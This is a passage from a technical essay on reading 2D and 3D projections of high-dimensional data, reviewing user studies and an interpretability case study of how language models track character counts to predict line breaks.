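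The survey counts a use as misuse if the task depends on something the method does not preserve. By this standard, t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, densities or the separation between classes. Most of the papers that looked for neighbours or clusters used a suitable method, but a much smaller share of those that compared distances or densities did. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse, but about half the uses of PCA and of multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, were also misuse.

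These rates are rough. Jeon and colleagues sometimes had to infer a paper's task from an example, and they judged only the method because almost none of the papers reported its settings. Their approval of t-SNE for finding outliers rests partly on a study in which people judged whether a point belonged to a cluster, and it does not cover the very remote points that Bergam and colleagues found inside clusters.

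Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use projections. Eight had adjusted t-SNE or UMAP settings by hand to get a pleasing or easily interpreted picture with well-separated groups. Four did so without understanding what the settings did. If someone adjusts the settings until the expected groups separate, the separation no longer confirms that the groups exist. Three of the 12 chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

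Eight specialists in projection methods, interviewed separately, all agreed that people still misuse t-SNE and UMAP despite published warnings. Five blamed the convenience of the software libraries. Two suggested that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters, and both methods exaggerate that separation.

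## Experiments with viewers: does the third dimension help?

A third coordinate gives the software more room to place points, but the viewer still looks at a flat screen and has to work out the depth. Experiments comparing how well people read 3D scenes and 2D plots have given conflicting results. Those on clusters mostly favour 2D, while some on distances and shapes favour 3D.

### Depth on a flat screen

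A screen shows each dot's horizontal and vertical position directly, but the viewer has to infer its depth from cues. The Embedding Projector uses dot size and fog. Another cue is occlusion, in which an opaque dot hides whatever is behind it. Solid objects also have shading and cast shadows, but separate dots have no surfaces to shade. For this reason, *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013) ranks clouds of dots among the worst cases for 3D display.

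Occlusion is a cue to depth, but in a dense cloud the front dots hide the back ones. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of 2D and 3D Projection Techniques* (Tian, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), specialists found outliers easier to spot in 2D, where white space surrounds them. In 3D, an outlier directly in front of the main cloud or behind it looks like part of the cloud.

Turning the scene adds the cue of motion parallax, in which dots at different depths move differently across the screen. Suppose two dots overlap on the screen, one a unit in front of the axis of rotation and the other a unit behind it. If the scene turns by 10 degrees, the dots slide in opposite directions and end up 2 × sin 10° ≈ 0.35 units apart.

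A dot at horizontal position x and depth z moves to x cos φ + z sin φ when the scene turns by an angle φ. Reversing both the sign of z and the direction of the turn leaves that position unchanged. Without perspective, fog or occlusion, someone watching an automatic rotation therefore can't tell the front of the scene from the back. A viewer who drags the scene with a mouse can, because they know which way it is turning. A screenshot has no motion parallax.

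### Telling clusters apart

Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory made the broadest comparison of ways to show clusters. They used 75 datasets, 31 real and 44 artificial. Of the artificial ones, 24 had entangled shapes meant to be the best possible case for 3D. They projected the data with PCA, a version of PCA that tolerates outliers, multidimensional scaling and t-SNE. They drew each result as a flat plot, a 3D plot that the viewer could rotate, and a matrix of flat plots, one for each pair of axes. Some of the projections failed to run, which left 816 plots.

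Two trained coders, one of them Sedlmair, each spent about 80 hours rating how clearly every coloured class stood apart from the others, from 1 to 5. Their ratings had an agreement score of 0.858, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual standard.

With PCA, the flat plot was good enough for 43 of the 75 datasets. The matrix made at least one class clearer by two points or more for another 18, and the 3D plot improved on both for three. With t-SNE, the corresponding numbers were 49, six and zero, and the 3D plots scored significantly worse overall than the other two kinds. In the remaining cases, no plot showed the classes or the projection failed. When Sedlmair and colleagues compared the plots across all four methods, a flat plot was good enough for 63 datasets, the matrix helped with six, and 3D helped with none. Even for the entangled shapes, a flat t-SNE map did better than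 the 3D plots.

The counting rule favours flat plots, because a 3D plot counted as helpful only if it clearly beat both alternatives. In the comparison across methods, it had to beat the best of four flat plots. Sedlmair and colleagues justify the rule by the extra time that rotation takes, but they relied on earlier research for this claim and did not time their coders. The coders also saw the classes in colour, so they were confirming known groups. Finding unknown groups in grey dots is harder, although Sedlmair and colleagues expect some of their findings to hold for that task.

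Tian, Zhai and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, 29 in all, in both 2D and 3D on eight datasets. They gave each picture three scores between 0 and 1. Trustworthiness falls when dots are neighbours in the picture but not in the data, and continuity falls when the picture separates true neighbours. The third score measures how well the order of distances in the picture matches their order in the data. On average, the third dimension raised these scores by only 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, and the gain was negligible for t-SNE and UMAP.

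Four visualisation specialists then compared 2D and 3D versions of 192 plots. The colours showed which variable best explained each neighbourhood of dots. The specialists found 43 of the plots too hard to understand in either version. For about 80 per cent of the rest, they judged the two versions equally good, and their preferences for the others were split roughly evenly between 2D and 3D. One specialist had ignored the effort of rotating the scene, and said that counting it would turn about 80 per cent of the ties into wins for 2D.

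The specialists consistently found t-SNE clearer in 2D. In one of the 3D versions, t-SNE spread the dots over a ball and put some of them inside, so it was hard to see which dots were on the same side. But the third dimension sometimes helped. In data on city pollution, the 2D plots packed the dots so tightly that viewers could not see a group with similar sulphur dioxide levels. In 3D, the group was visible above the other dots, although only from some angles.

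### Judging distances and shapes

The best evidence for 3D comes from Poco, Etemadpour and colleagues (2011), in *A Framework for Exploring Multidimensional Data with 3D Projections*. They gave 12 people a collection of 681 documents, each described by 2,993 numbers. The software grouped the documents into coloured clusters and laid them out in 2D and 3D with Least Square Projection, which positions a few control points, then places every other point among its neighbours.

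The participants did six tasks with each layout. Everyone counted the clusters correctly and found a particular document in both layouts, but took significantly longer in 3D. The third dimension made no significant difference when they ranked clusters by density or listed the ones that overlapped. It helped them name the cluster closest to a given document, a task they did twice with different documents.

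Over all six tasks, participants were 74.4 per cent correct in 3D and 64.3 per cent in 2D. Without the two tasks that everyone got right, the averages are about 62 and 46 per cent. Tasks took an average of 59.3 seconds in 3D and 40.7 seconds in 2D. The gain in accuracy is suggestive but uncertain, because Poco and colleagues tested four tasks for differences in accuracy, and a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The two significant results had p-values of 0.0156 and 0.0195.

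3D would plausibly help most with judging distances. On a larger collection of 2,841 scientific papers, Poco and colleagues found that the 3D layout kept more of each paper's true neighbours close to it, however many neighbours they counted. A third coordinate can correct the distance between two clusters, but it adds little for someone counting clusters that already have different colours.

Sedlmair and colleagues cite two studies that are less favourable to 3D. In an experiment by Westerman and Cribbin, people searched 2D plots at least as well as 3D ones, even when the 2D plot held only 50 to 70 per cent of the variance in the 3D one. In a usability study by Newby, people could find their way through a 3D cloud of documents but had difficulty judging distances and became disoriented. So even if a 3D layout preserves distances better, some viewers may not read them correctly.

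*The Subspace Voyager* (Wang and Mueller, 2016) tested whether a tool for rotating high-dimensional data helps people recognise shapes. Ten graduate students with no experience of visual analytics looked at a cloud of dots forming a hollow tube with a stick inside, tilted relative to all the axes. None of them found the stick in a matrix of flat plots, although eight asked for pen and paper to work out the shape. When they could rotate the cloud, all ten found it, in 48 seconds on average.

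The test conditions strongly favoured rotation. The data had only three dimensions, so the 3D view lost nothing. The plots in the matrix showed the data only from straight along the axes, and Wang and Mueller expected them to fail because the stick is visible only from other angles. A single flat plot of the view down the tube would have shown a ring with a dot in the middle. The students needed the right angle, and rotation was a quick way to find it. They had also studied the matrix before they began to rotate the cloud.

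Wang and Mueller's second task used more realistic data, 900 records with ten attributes each from a sales department. The students first saw two still projections. Eight reported two clusters, and the other two suspected a third. They then moved a slider that gradually turned one projection into the other, and all ten saw three clusters. One student said about the third cluster, "it's really the motion by which you can tell". The slider passes through a series of flat projections, much as the Grand Tour does. Dots in the same cluster tend to move together, so motion can separate groups that overlap in a still projection.

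Moving views may also help people notice errors in a t-SNE map. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a chapter of Jayani Lakshika's doctoral thesis, describes an online experiment in which 127 people saw a still 2D map beside a moving tour of linear projections and judged whether both showed the same data. The data had four dimensions and three clusters of different shapes, and the maps came from t-SNE, UMAP and three other methods.

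The analysis covers 1,905 judgements in which the map and the tour showed the same data. From the least to the most separated clusters, the odds of a correct answer roughly tripled for UMAP but fell by more than 90 per cent for t-SNE. In one dataset, t-SNE had split a cluster in two, so the map showed four clusters while the tour showed three, and people who answered "different" had noticed a real discrepancy. In another dataset, t-SNE matched the tour better than UMAP did, so neither method's maps are always easier to recognise.

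The analysis leaves out the trials with different data, so anyone inclined to answer "same" would score well. This makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret, but it does not explain why the trends for t-SNE and UMAP went in opposite directions.

### Choosing the angle

Two clusters a distance D apart in a 3D scene appear D sin θ apart on the screen (ignoring perspective), where θ is the angle between the line of sight and the line joining them. They coincide if the viewer looks along that line. From about 13 per cent of viewpoints, they appear less than half their true distance apart. Seven clusters form 21 pairs, so a picture from a random angle shows, on average, about three pairs at less than half their true distance.

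Castelein, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint-Based Quality for Analyzing and Exploring 3D Multidimensional Projections*, measured how much the viewing angle affects the quality of 3D projections of real data. They point out that the usual quality scores overrate 3D projections because they include the depth coordinate, which the viewer does not see. For each of 30 scenes, made by applying five methods to six datasets, they instead scored the flat picture seen from 1,000 viewpoints spread evenly around the scene.

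Most viewpoints scored fairly high, and a few scored poorly. Many scenes had viewpoints that beat the separate 2D plot of the same data on continuity or on distances, but few had any that beat it on trustworthiness. Viewpoints with similar scores could look very different. For an air-quality dataset, the best and worst viewpoints differed by only 0.02 in continuity, but the worst one piled the dots on top of each other and hid most of the structure.

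Castelein and colleagues then asked 22 people to explore six scenes and choose three viewpoints for each from which the coloured groups looked well separated. The chosen viewpoints tended to have high quality scores even when the software hid the scores, and higher ones when it displayed them. Afterwards, the participants rated whether a 3D projection seen from various viewpoints shows the structure of data better than a 2D one. Their average agreement was 5.94 on a seven-point scale.

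This result measures preference, since the task had no right answers. The participants compared a single fixed 2D plot with the best 3D angles they could find. About 50 people received invitations, and the 22 who downloaded the 3D tool may have been the ones who liked the idea.

An author preparing a screenshot may do exactly what these participants did and turn the scene until the colours separate. This can create an impression of structure from meaningless labels, especially when there are few dots. Suppose that a scene has seven dots, such as the average activations for the seven weekdays, and that someone divides them into two groups at random. In a flat plot, a straight line can separate the groups for 42 of the 126 possible divisions, or 33 per cent. In a 3D scene, some angle shows the groups on opposite sides of a line for 82 of the 126, or 65 per cent. (Both figures assume that the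 dots have no special alignment.)

With 20 dots, the chance of a perfect separation in 3D falls to about 0.2 per cent. It is therefore much harder to separate hundreds of individual activations cleanly by turning the scene than to separate a few averages. But an author can still choose an angle that makes a partial overlap look smaller than it does from most angles.

The viewing angle also changes how much of the variance a screenshot shows. Suppose the three axes of a PCA scene hold 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the variance. A front view, with the first two axes across the screen, shows 50 per cent, which is the most any angle can show. A view along the first axis shows only 30 per cent. A caption that gives 60 per cent for the whole scene therefore overstates what any screenshot contains. An angle that shows less variance may still be the best for showing a particular difference, but readers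 need to know that the author chose it.

An interactive scene lets readers check other angles. The specialists in Tian, Zhai and colleagues' study valued this control, and noted that viewers could interpret the same data differently from different viewpoints. The opening view still matters because some readers will never change it.

### Preference, confidence and understanding

All 12 participants in Poco and colleagues' experiment preferred the 3D system. Their average confidence was significantly higher in 3D, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.6 in 2D. But they were slower in 3D, and their accuracy improved significantly on only two of the six tasks, so preference and confidence alone would have overstated the benefit of 3D.

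The two coders in Sedlmair and colleagues' study also recorded which kind of plot they found most helpful. One tended to choose 3D, and the other flat plots and matrices. Their agreement on this question was only 0.46, although they agreed closely on how well each plot separated the classes. The researchers therefore left the preferences out of their analysis.

Studies of tools that explain neural networks often rely on this kind of self-report. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows a small network during training as a flat diagram of circles and lines, with green pulses for the forward pass and red ones for the error signals that adjust the weights. The researchers asked 31 graduate students who had already studied neural networks to try NeuroViz and six other tools for five to seven minutes each.

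Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that over 70 per cent of participants said the visualisations made neural network training seem more transparent. The 19 people who said so were 73 per cent of the 26 who gave a clear answer, but 61 per cent of all 31 participants. The question was about the tools in general, not NeuroViz alone. The students also rated how much each tool improved their understanding, but they were not tested on it, for example by being asked to predict whether a weight would rise or fall after a given error.

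NeuroViz also received the highest trust rating, 4.20 out of 5. The trust questions covered, among other things, whether people could rely on the tool and felt confident in its results. The study included no deliberately misleading display, so it could not show whether the students would have trusted one just as much.

One of the other six tools was Bycroft's 3D *LLM Visualization*. It scored 67.2 out of 100 for usability, compared with 81.0 for NeuroViz, but the two tools explain different things. Transformer Explainer is a closer match, because it also shows how a language model processes text, but in 2D. It scored 66.9. Their trust ratings were nearly identical, at 3.85 for the 3D tool and 3.89 for the 2D one. The third dimension seems to have made little difference to how people rated these two tools, although they also differ in other ways.

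A test of understanding needs questions with known answers. For the weekday scene, a researcher could ask viewers which two clusters are closest in the full activation space. Viewers could also predict how the model's answer will change when the slider moves an activation, and the researcher could run the model to check. To measure overtrust, the researcher could mix in scenes made from shuffled labels or random walks and record how often viewers confidently describe a pattern in them.

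### Why the results differ, and what applies to activations

Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from their different tasks. A flat plot is usually enough to confirm that coloured classes are separate. A third coordinate can help viewers judge distances if they manage to read it, and they need the right angle to see a shape like the tube and stick.

Whether the third dimension helps also depends on the projection method. A 3D PCA scene contains the 2D PCA plot as its front view, so the third axis can only add information. With t-SNE or UMAP, the software computes a new layout for 3D, and there may be no angle that reproduces the 2D map. If the 2D map already separates the clusters, the 3D layout may mainly add overlap. This fits Sedlmair and colleagues' result that 3D occasionally helped with PCA but never with t-SNE.

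The studies also differed in how strong their flat alternatives were. Wang and Mueller compared rotation with a fixed matrix that could not show the stick, while Sedlmair and colleagues compared each 3D plot with flat plots from four methods. Poco and colleagues found that people took 46 per cent longer in 3D, but they reported time and accuracy separately, so a reader who cares only about accuracy can ignore the extra time.

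Expertise may matter less than the data. Poco and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts, although 12 people are too few to rule out a difference. In a pilot with five people and six datasets, Sedlmair and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on the data and not on differences between the people. This is a reason to give weight to their main study, which used 75 datasets but only two coders, and to be cautious about results from one document collection or one artificial tube.

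None of these experiments used clouds of language-model activations, and most of their data had far fewer dimensions. The median dataset in Sedlmair and colleagues' study had seven dimensions, and the largest had 159. Tian, Zhai and colleagues' specialists saw data with at most 30. The closest in size was Poco and colleagues' document collection, which had 2,993 dimensions, and there 3D did help with distances. But Castelein and colleagues' participants had a weaker preference for 3D for a 1,000-dimensional collection of news texts, and the researchers suggest that the advantage of 3D may shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

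A flat plot should be enough to check whether the seven coloured clusters of weekday activations in Llama 3.1 8B are separate. A third axis can matter for checking whether they form a ring, as it did when Gupta and colleagues varied the clock time in their prompts. A viewer could find such a ring by rotating a 3D scene, but a matrix of three flat plots would also show it, without the need to judge depth.

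The globe of stars that Berdnikov and Liokumovich recovered from several language models is a better case for 3D. A flat view of a globe puts the front and back halves on top of each other, so stars on opposite sides of the sky can appear as neighbours. When the globe turns, the two halves move in opposite directions, so the viewer can tell them apart.

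## Case study: how a language model counts characters

Experiments with viewers measure how well people read a 3D scene. Researchers who study a model also have probes, features and interventions, so a scene is worth drawing only if it adds something to those methods. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses 3D views alongside all three to explain how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The paper is detailed enough for readers to separate what the 3D views contributed from what the other methods established.

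Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. It has to do this without seeing the page, because its input is only a sequence of token numbers, which contains neither the length of each token nor the width of the lines.

In the study's main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and " aluminum." needs another ten, so the model should break the line. It gives a line break a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the missing word is "tin", which fits.

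### From features to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. In hindsight, they were looking for the wrong quantities. They had not separated the current position in the line from the line's total width, and did not expect the model to store the width only at the line breaks.

The researchers used a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and graphed how the active features influenced each other on the aluminium prompt. Two features were active on the word "called". One responded when the line had reached about 35 to 55 characters, and the other at about 45 to 65.

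To find out what such features respond to in general, the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count and found ten features whose activity rises and falls smoothly, each over its own stretch of the line. The stretches get wider towards the end of the line, and at most counts two features are active at once.

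This overlap suggested that the ten features might be pieces of one continuous object. The researchers therefore averaged the layer 2 residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six axes kept 95 per cent of the variance. They plotted the averages in two 3D views, one using the first three axes and the other using the next three. The first view shows a curve that looks like a helix, and the second shows a more complicated twist. The ten feature directions, drawn in the same views, lie along the curve.

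In these views, the ten separate detectors can be described more simply as a single curve along which the count increases. To check this description, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from the ten features alone and averaged the results. The rebuilt curve closely followed the original, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

But the features had already pointed to the count, so the views did not discover it. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 also shows, without the views, that the count is present. It predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so its predictions account for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the true count. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, this doesn't imply that the counts lie on a straight line. For example, a linear probe can recover t perfectly from the third coordinate of the helix (cos t, sin t, t).

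The 150 dots also look more precise than the model is. A second set of probes, which classify each activation as one of the 150 possible counts, has a typical error of 5 characters. The averages for 42 and 43 characters are separate dots in the scene, but a probe often could not distinguish the two counts from a single activation.

### Removing the count and replacing it

The claim that the model uses the count rests on two interventions. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of one early layer's activations that lies along the leading axes of the count averages. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the count axes made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

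The random subspace is a fairly weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, six random axes hold almost none of an activation, so deleting nearly any six axes with high variance would do more damage. The difference between line breaks and other tokens is stronger evidence, because general damage would have affected both.

For the second intervention, the researchers changed the count without deleting it. At the end of the aluminium prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count c:

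new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c.

They did this at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, giving "also" a count 6 lower than "called" to keep the two consistent. If the model compares this count with the line width, a low enough value of c should make room for "aluminum" and remove the line break. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation altered the model's choice.

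The experiment supports the six-dimensional subspace as a whole, not the particular helix in the first view, because a 3D scene can show only three of the six dimensions. It also moves activations only directly from one average to another.

Gurnee and colleagues also made a prediction about text that can be tested without access to activations. Some attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had only a moderate effect, and most of those with a large effect were related to code or were separators. Insertions that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to have larger effects.

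### Two curves and a rotation

A count is useful only when compared with the line width, and the 3D views contributed more here. The activation at each line break encodes the width of the line that just ended, on a separate curve. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones by multiplying each activation by a weight matrix and taking the dot product of the results. It attends most to the tokens with the highest dot products.

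If the count i and the width k were positions on a straight line, the score would be proportional to i × k. It would be highest for long lines and high counts, whether or not the two were close to each other. On a circle, the comparison is easy. Put count i at the angle iδ and width k at the angle kδ, and let the head's weights rotate the counts by εδ. The dot product is then

cos((k − i − ε)δ),

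which is highest when k = i + ε, that is, when ε characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar with the real curves. They trained one probe for each count and one for each width, and drew the probes' weights in a shared 3D view. They then multiplied both sets of weights by one head's matrices and drew the results. The head twists the counts so that each lines up with a slightly larger width.

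The cosines behind this picture are stronger evidence than the picture, because vectors that overlap in a projection may not be close in the full space. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, archival version) reports that in the residual stream, the best match between a count and a width has a cosine of only about 0.25 and occurs when the two are equal. After the head's matrices transform the vectors, the best match has a cosine of almost 1 and occurs when the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

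The output of one such head lies almost on a straight line, and the head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. The researchers inferred from this that other heads must supply the missing curvature, and they found them. The heads usually come in sets of about three, each with a different offset. The output of one varies most at 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 remaining characters, that of another at 10 to 20, and that of a third at 5 to 15. The sum of their outputs spaces the distances evenly along a curve in two dimensions, which capture 92 per cent of the variance of the averages. Deleting this plane also made the model worse at predicting line breaks, and replacing the position within it changed the model's choice on the aluminium prompt.

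The counting curve forms in much the same way. Each important head in the first layer writes roughly along a ray, and their outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

Near the end of the network, the model has to combine the remaining space with the length of the next word. The averages for these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single plane in a 3D view separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it does not. When Gurnee and colleagues used this plane to score positions in real text, a position before a line break scored higher than a position without one 91 per cent of the time. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from the model guessing the next word incorrectly.

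### Why the curve has ripples

The counting curve bends unevenly. The average for 60 characters is similar to the averages for nearby counts. Its cosine similarity with the averages for larger counts becomes negative further along the line, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, an engineering term for the oscillations that follow a sharp signal.

The explanation starts with a circle of 150 points, each of which should have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but the case of interest has only five.

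The cosine between two of these vectors depends only on the number of steps d between them, so it is a sum of waves around the circle, like the month and chord patterns described earlier. A very narrow peak needs many waves of nearly equal strength. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest waves (each wave needs two dimensions, for its sine and cosine). If they are equally strong, the cosine becomes

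[1 + 2 cos(2πd/150) + 2 cos(4πd/150)] / 5.

This is 1 at d = 0, falls to 0 at 30 steps and to −0.25 at about 44, then rises through 0 at 60 steps and reaches +0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The fast waves that would have cancelled these swings no longer fit. In a 3D view, the second wave makes the loop move up and down as it goes round.

Gurnee and colleagues also provide an interactive simulation of the same idea. It places 100 points on a sphere in a space of 3 to 8 dimensions. Each point is attracted to its nearest neighbours along the sequence and repelled by the rest. The viewer can rotate the result, change the number of dimensions and restart the simulation. Fewer dimensions or a wider zone of attraction makes the ripples gentler. In three dimensions, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Because the simulation contains no language model, it shows that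 crowding is enough to produce ripples, but not whether crowding produced them in Claude.

Other measurements fit the explanation. The ringing grows stronger as the count becomes sharper over the first four layers, just as it does in the simulation when the zone of attraction narrows. Pure waves also describe the real curve well, explaining at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of PCA axes, which explain the most variance possible. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the uneven spacing of the counts, since using pure waves assumes that the curve looks the same everywhere.

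PCA can create ripples in the drawn curve, because projecting onto a few axes also removes the fast waves. But the ringing here also appears in the cosines between the probes' weight vectors and between the feature directions, which need no 3D projection. A random walk's PCA view is full of waves too, but the similarity between its centred positions in the full space falls off from each point and does not turn positive again. Checking the cosines before projecting is therefore a simple way to tell whether the ringing is in the model or comes from the projection.

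Karkada and colleagues offer another account of ripples, in which the faster waves reflect how often words appear near each other. They cite the counting curve as one motivation for their theory. However, the model has to compute a character count by adding up token lengths, since the count is not a word in the text, so their theory does not apply to it directly. Each account may be right for different curves.

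### The repetition on open models

In February 2026, Sinii and Balagansky repeated part of the study on models whose weights anyone can download (*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, T-Tech). They took 1,000 web documents, wrapped them at 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break.

Sinii and Balagansky first tested whether the models break lines correctly. GPT-2 chose a line break at only 12 to 20 per cent of the places where the text had one, depending on the model's size, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for Gemma 2. Size was not decisive, since Pythia-410m, a small research model, reached 63.8 per cent while the much larger GPT-2 XL reached only 19.7. They suggest that the difference comes from the training data, though they did not train models on different data to test this. Their score covers only places where a break belongs,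 so it would not penalise a model that also breaks lines too early.

They then fitted a linear probe at each layer, chose the layer with the highest R² and ran PCA on the average activation for each count at that layer.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance of the averages on three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
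| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

The count can therefore be read from several families of open models, and the better ones show smooth curves with the counts in order. The best layer is later than in Claude, where the probe already worked after layer 1. The clearest helix usually appears in the first three axes, and the next three are less ordered than in Claude.

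The layers are hard to compare between the studies because Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths, while T-Tech's texts use a single width. With mixed widths, a count of 40 could occur near the end of one line and near the beginning of another. In T-Tech's texts, a token 40 characters into a line always has about 110 characters left, so a probe trained on them could read either the count or the remaining space. Claude works out the remaining space after it has the count, so a signal that mixes the two would probably peak later. This could explain some of the delay in the open models, but testing it would require texts with several widths.

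The probe scores also do not closely match the models' behaviour. The count is slightly easier to read in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, but the smaller model chooses a line break at only 36.1 per cent of the right places, against 63.8 per cent for the larger one. Gemma 3 models predict line breaks well, at 64 to 75 per cent, although the probe on Gemma-3-4B has an R² below 0.5. Sinii and Balagansky describe their probes as correlational. They did not delete or replace the count, so their results reproduce the curve but not the evidence that a model uses it.

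They did repeat the search for features, using published sparse autoencoders for three of the models. The 20 features that varied most with the count peaked at positions spread over nearly the whole line, as in Claude. One Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. The automatic descriptions of such features often missed their connection with the count, so someone relying on the labels in a feature viewer could overlook these features.

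When the researchers projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected feature directions, the curves for Llama and Gemma-2-9B hardly changed. This is an easier test than the one Gurnee and colleagues ran on Claude, because a projection can combine the directions in whatever proportions fit best, whereas their test used the amounts that the features contributed.

### Which way the helix turns

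T-Tech measured how each curve rotates in the plane of the first two PCA axes. The angle changes by an average of +1.94 degrees from one count to the next in Llama and +1.90 in Qwen, so both curves run anticlockwise. The curves for Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 run clockwise, with averages of −1.76 and −1.82 degrees. T-Tech concludes that the direction of the helix depends on the model.

The measurement cannot support this conclusion, because the signs of PCA axes are arbitrary. Reversing the second axis would turn Llama's +1.94 into −1.94 without changing the model or the data.

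The average step in angle is a poor measure of how orderly the curve is. When the steps are added up, the intermediate angles cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last angles, plus any whole turns. The average therefore measures only the total rotation, which is about 289 degrees for Llama (149 steps of 1.94 degrees) and 271 degrees for GPT-2, so the two models look similar by this measure.

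The share of steps that go in the same direction as the average is a more useful figure, and it does not depend on the signs of the axes. It is 99.2 per cent for Llama, 97.7 for Qwen, 80.0 for Gemma-2-9B and 57.7 for GPT-2. Llama's curve therefore rotates steadily, while GPT-2's often turns back. Gemma-2-9B ranks third despite having the best probe score. A view of two axes may miss some of the order in its curve, since its fourth axis accounts for another 3.7 per cent of the variance.

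### Averages and single activations

The percentages in the last column of the table are for 150 averages, and single activations may behave very differently. The total variance of the activations is the variance of the averages plus the scatter of the activations around them. If the averages have a variance of 1 and the scatter a variance of 9, a 3D view that keeps 97 per cent of the variance of the averages keeps 0.97 out of a total of 10. This is 9.7 per cent of the variance of the activations, plus the little scatter that lies along the same three axes.

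Averaging hides the scatter. With 1,000 documents of at least ten lines each, and tokens of four or five characters, each average probably covers more than 2,000 tokens. If the scatter is independent from token to token, averaging reduces its variance from 9 to less than 0.005, so the curve looks smooth.

The probe scores give an idea of how much the smooth curves conceal. If all 150 counts are equally common, their standard deviation is about 43 characters. An R² of 0.791, as in Llama, then corresponds to a typical error of √(1 − 0.791) × 43, or about 20 characters. For Gemma-3-4B the error is about 31 characters, even though three axes hold 98.2 per cent of the variance of its averages, the highest share in the table. Gemma-2-9B has the most readable count and, apart from GPT-2, the lowest share. (A probe that can follow the curve might do better than these linear ones.)

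A few unusual averages can also produce a high share. Gemma 3 models contain some extremely large coordinates, and one that is active at only a few counts could dominate the PCA. T-Tech does not report checking for this.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) applied the same approach to other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They warn that a high share of variance among averages does not show that individual tokens lie near a curve.

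Their results for nested brackets illustrate the problem. In the middle and late layers, a single axis holds more than 90 per cent of the variance of the average activations for depths 0 to 10. Yet a probe trained to identify a token's depth is right at least 99 per cent of the time on its training tokens but only 53 to 57 per cent of the time on new ones, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 is clearly separate. Any set of points in two tight clumps has nearly all its variance on one axis, so the 90 per cent may mostly reflect the difference between being inside and outside brackets.

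Table columns gave a neat curve, but not every ordered quantity did. A probe identified the columns with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Python indentation needed two or three axes. The size of numbers, measured in digits, needed four or five, and the averages did not follow the order of the sizes.

Bassi and Tomar also intervened on the activations by replacing the part of an activation along the three leading axes with the same part from a token with a different label. For every task and model, this reduced the accuracy of the probes more than 28 times as much as replacing the part along three random directions. But a linear probe relies on the directions in which the averages differ, so it will fail when the activation changes along those directions, whether or not the model uses them. As Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, the experiment locates the information but does not test the model's behaviour.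 Gurnee and colleagues did test behaviour, by measuring how their interventions changed the model's own predictions.

### A period of 155 characters

T-Tech also fitted a straight line to the angle as the character count increases, to find how many characters a full turn would take. The fit gave 154.7 for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. The report gives these periods in tokens, but its positions are character counts. T-Tech notes that the periods match the length of the wrapped lines. A reader could easily conclude that the models track their position in a line with an angle that makes one full turn per line.

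A simpler possibility is that the range of counts sampled sets the wavelengths, though this is an inference from the mathematics and not a result of either study. PCA produces waves from smooth ordered data, and these waves stretch to fit the range sampled, as they do for the random walk of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein. Here the counts run from 0 to 149 because the lines are 150 characters wide.

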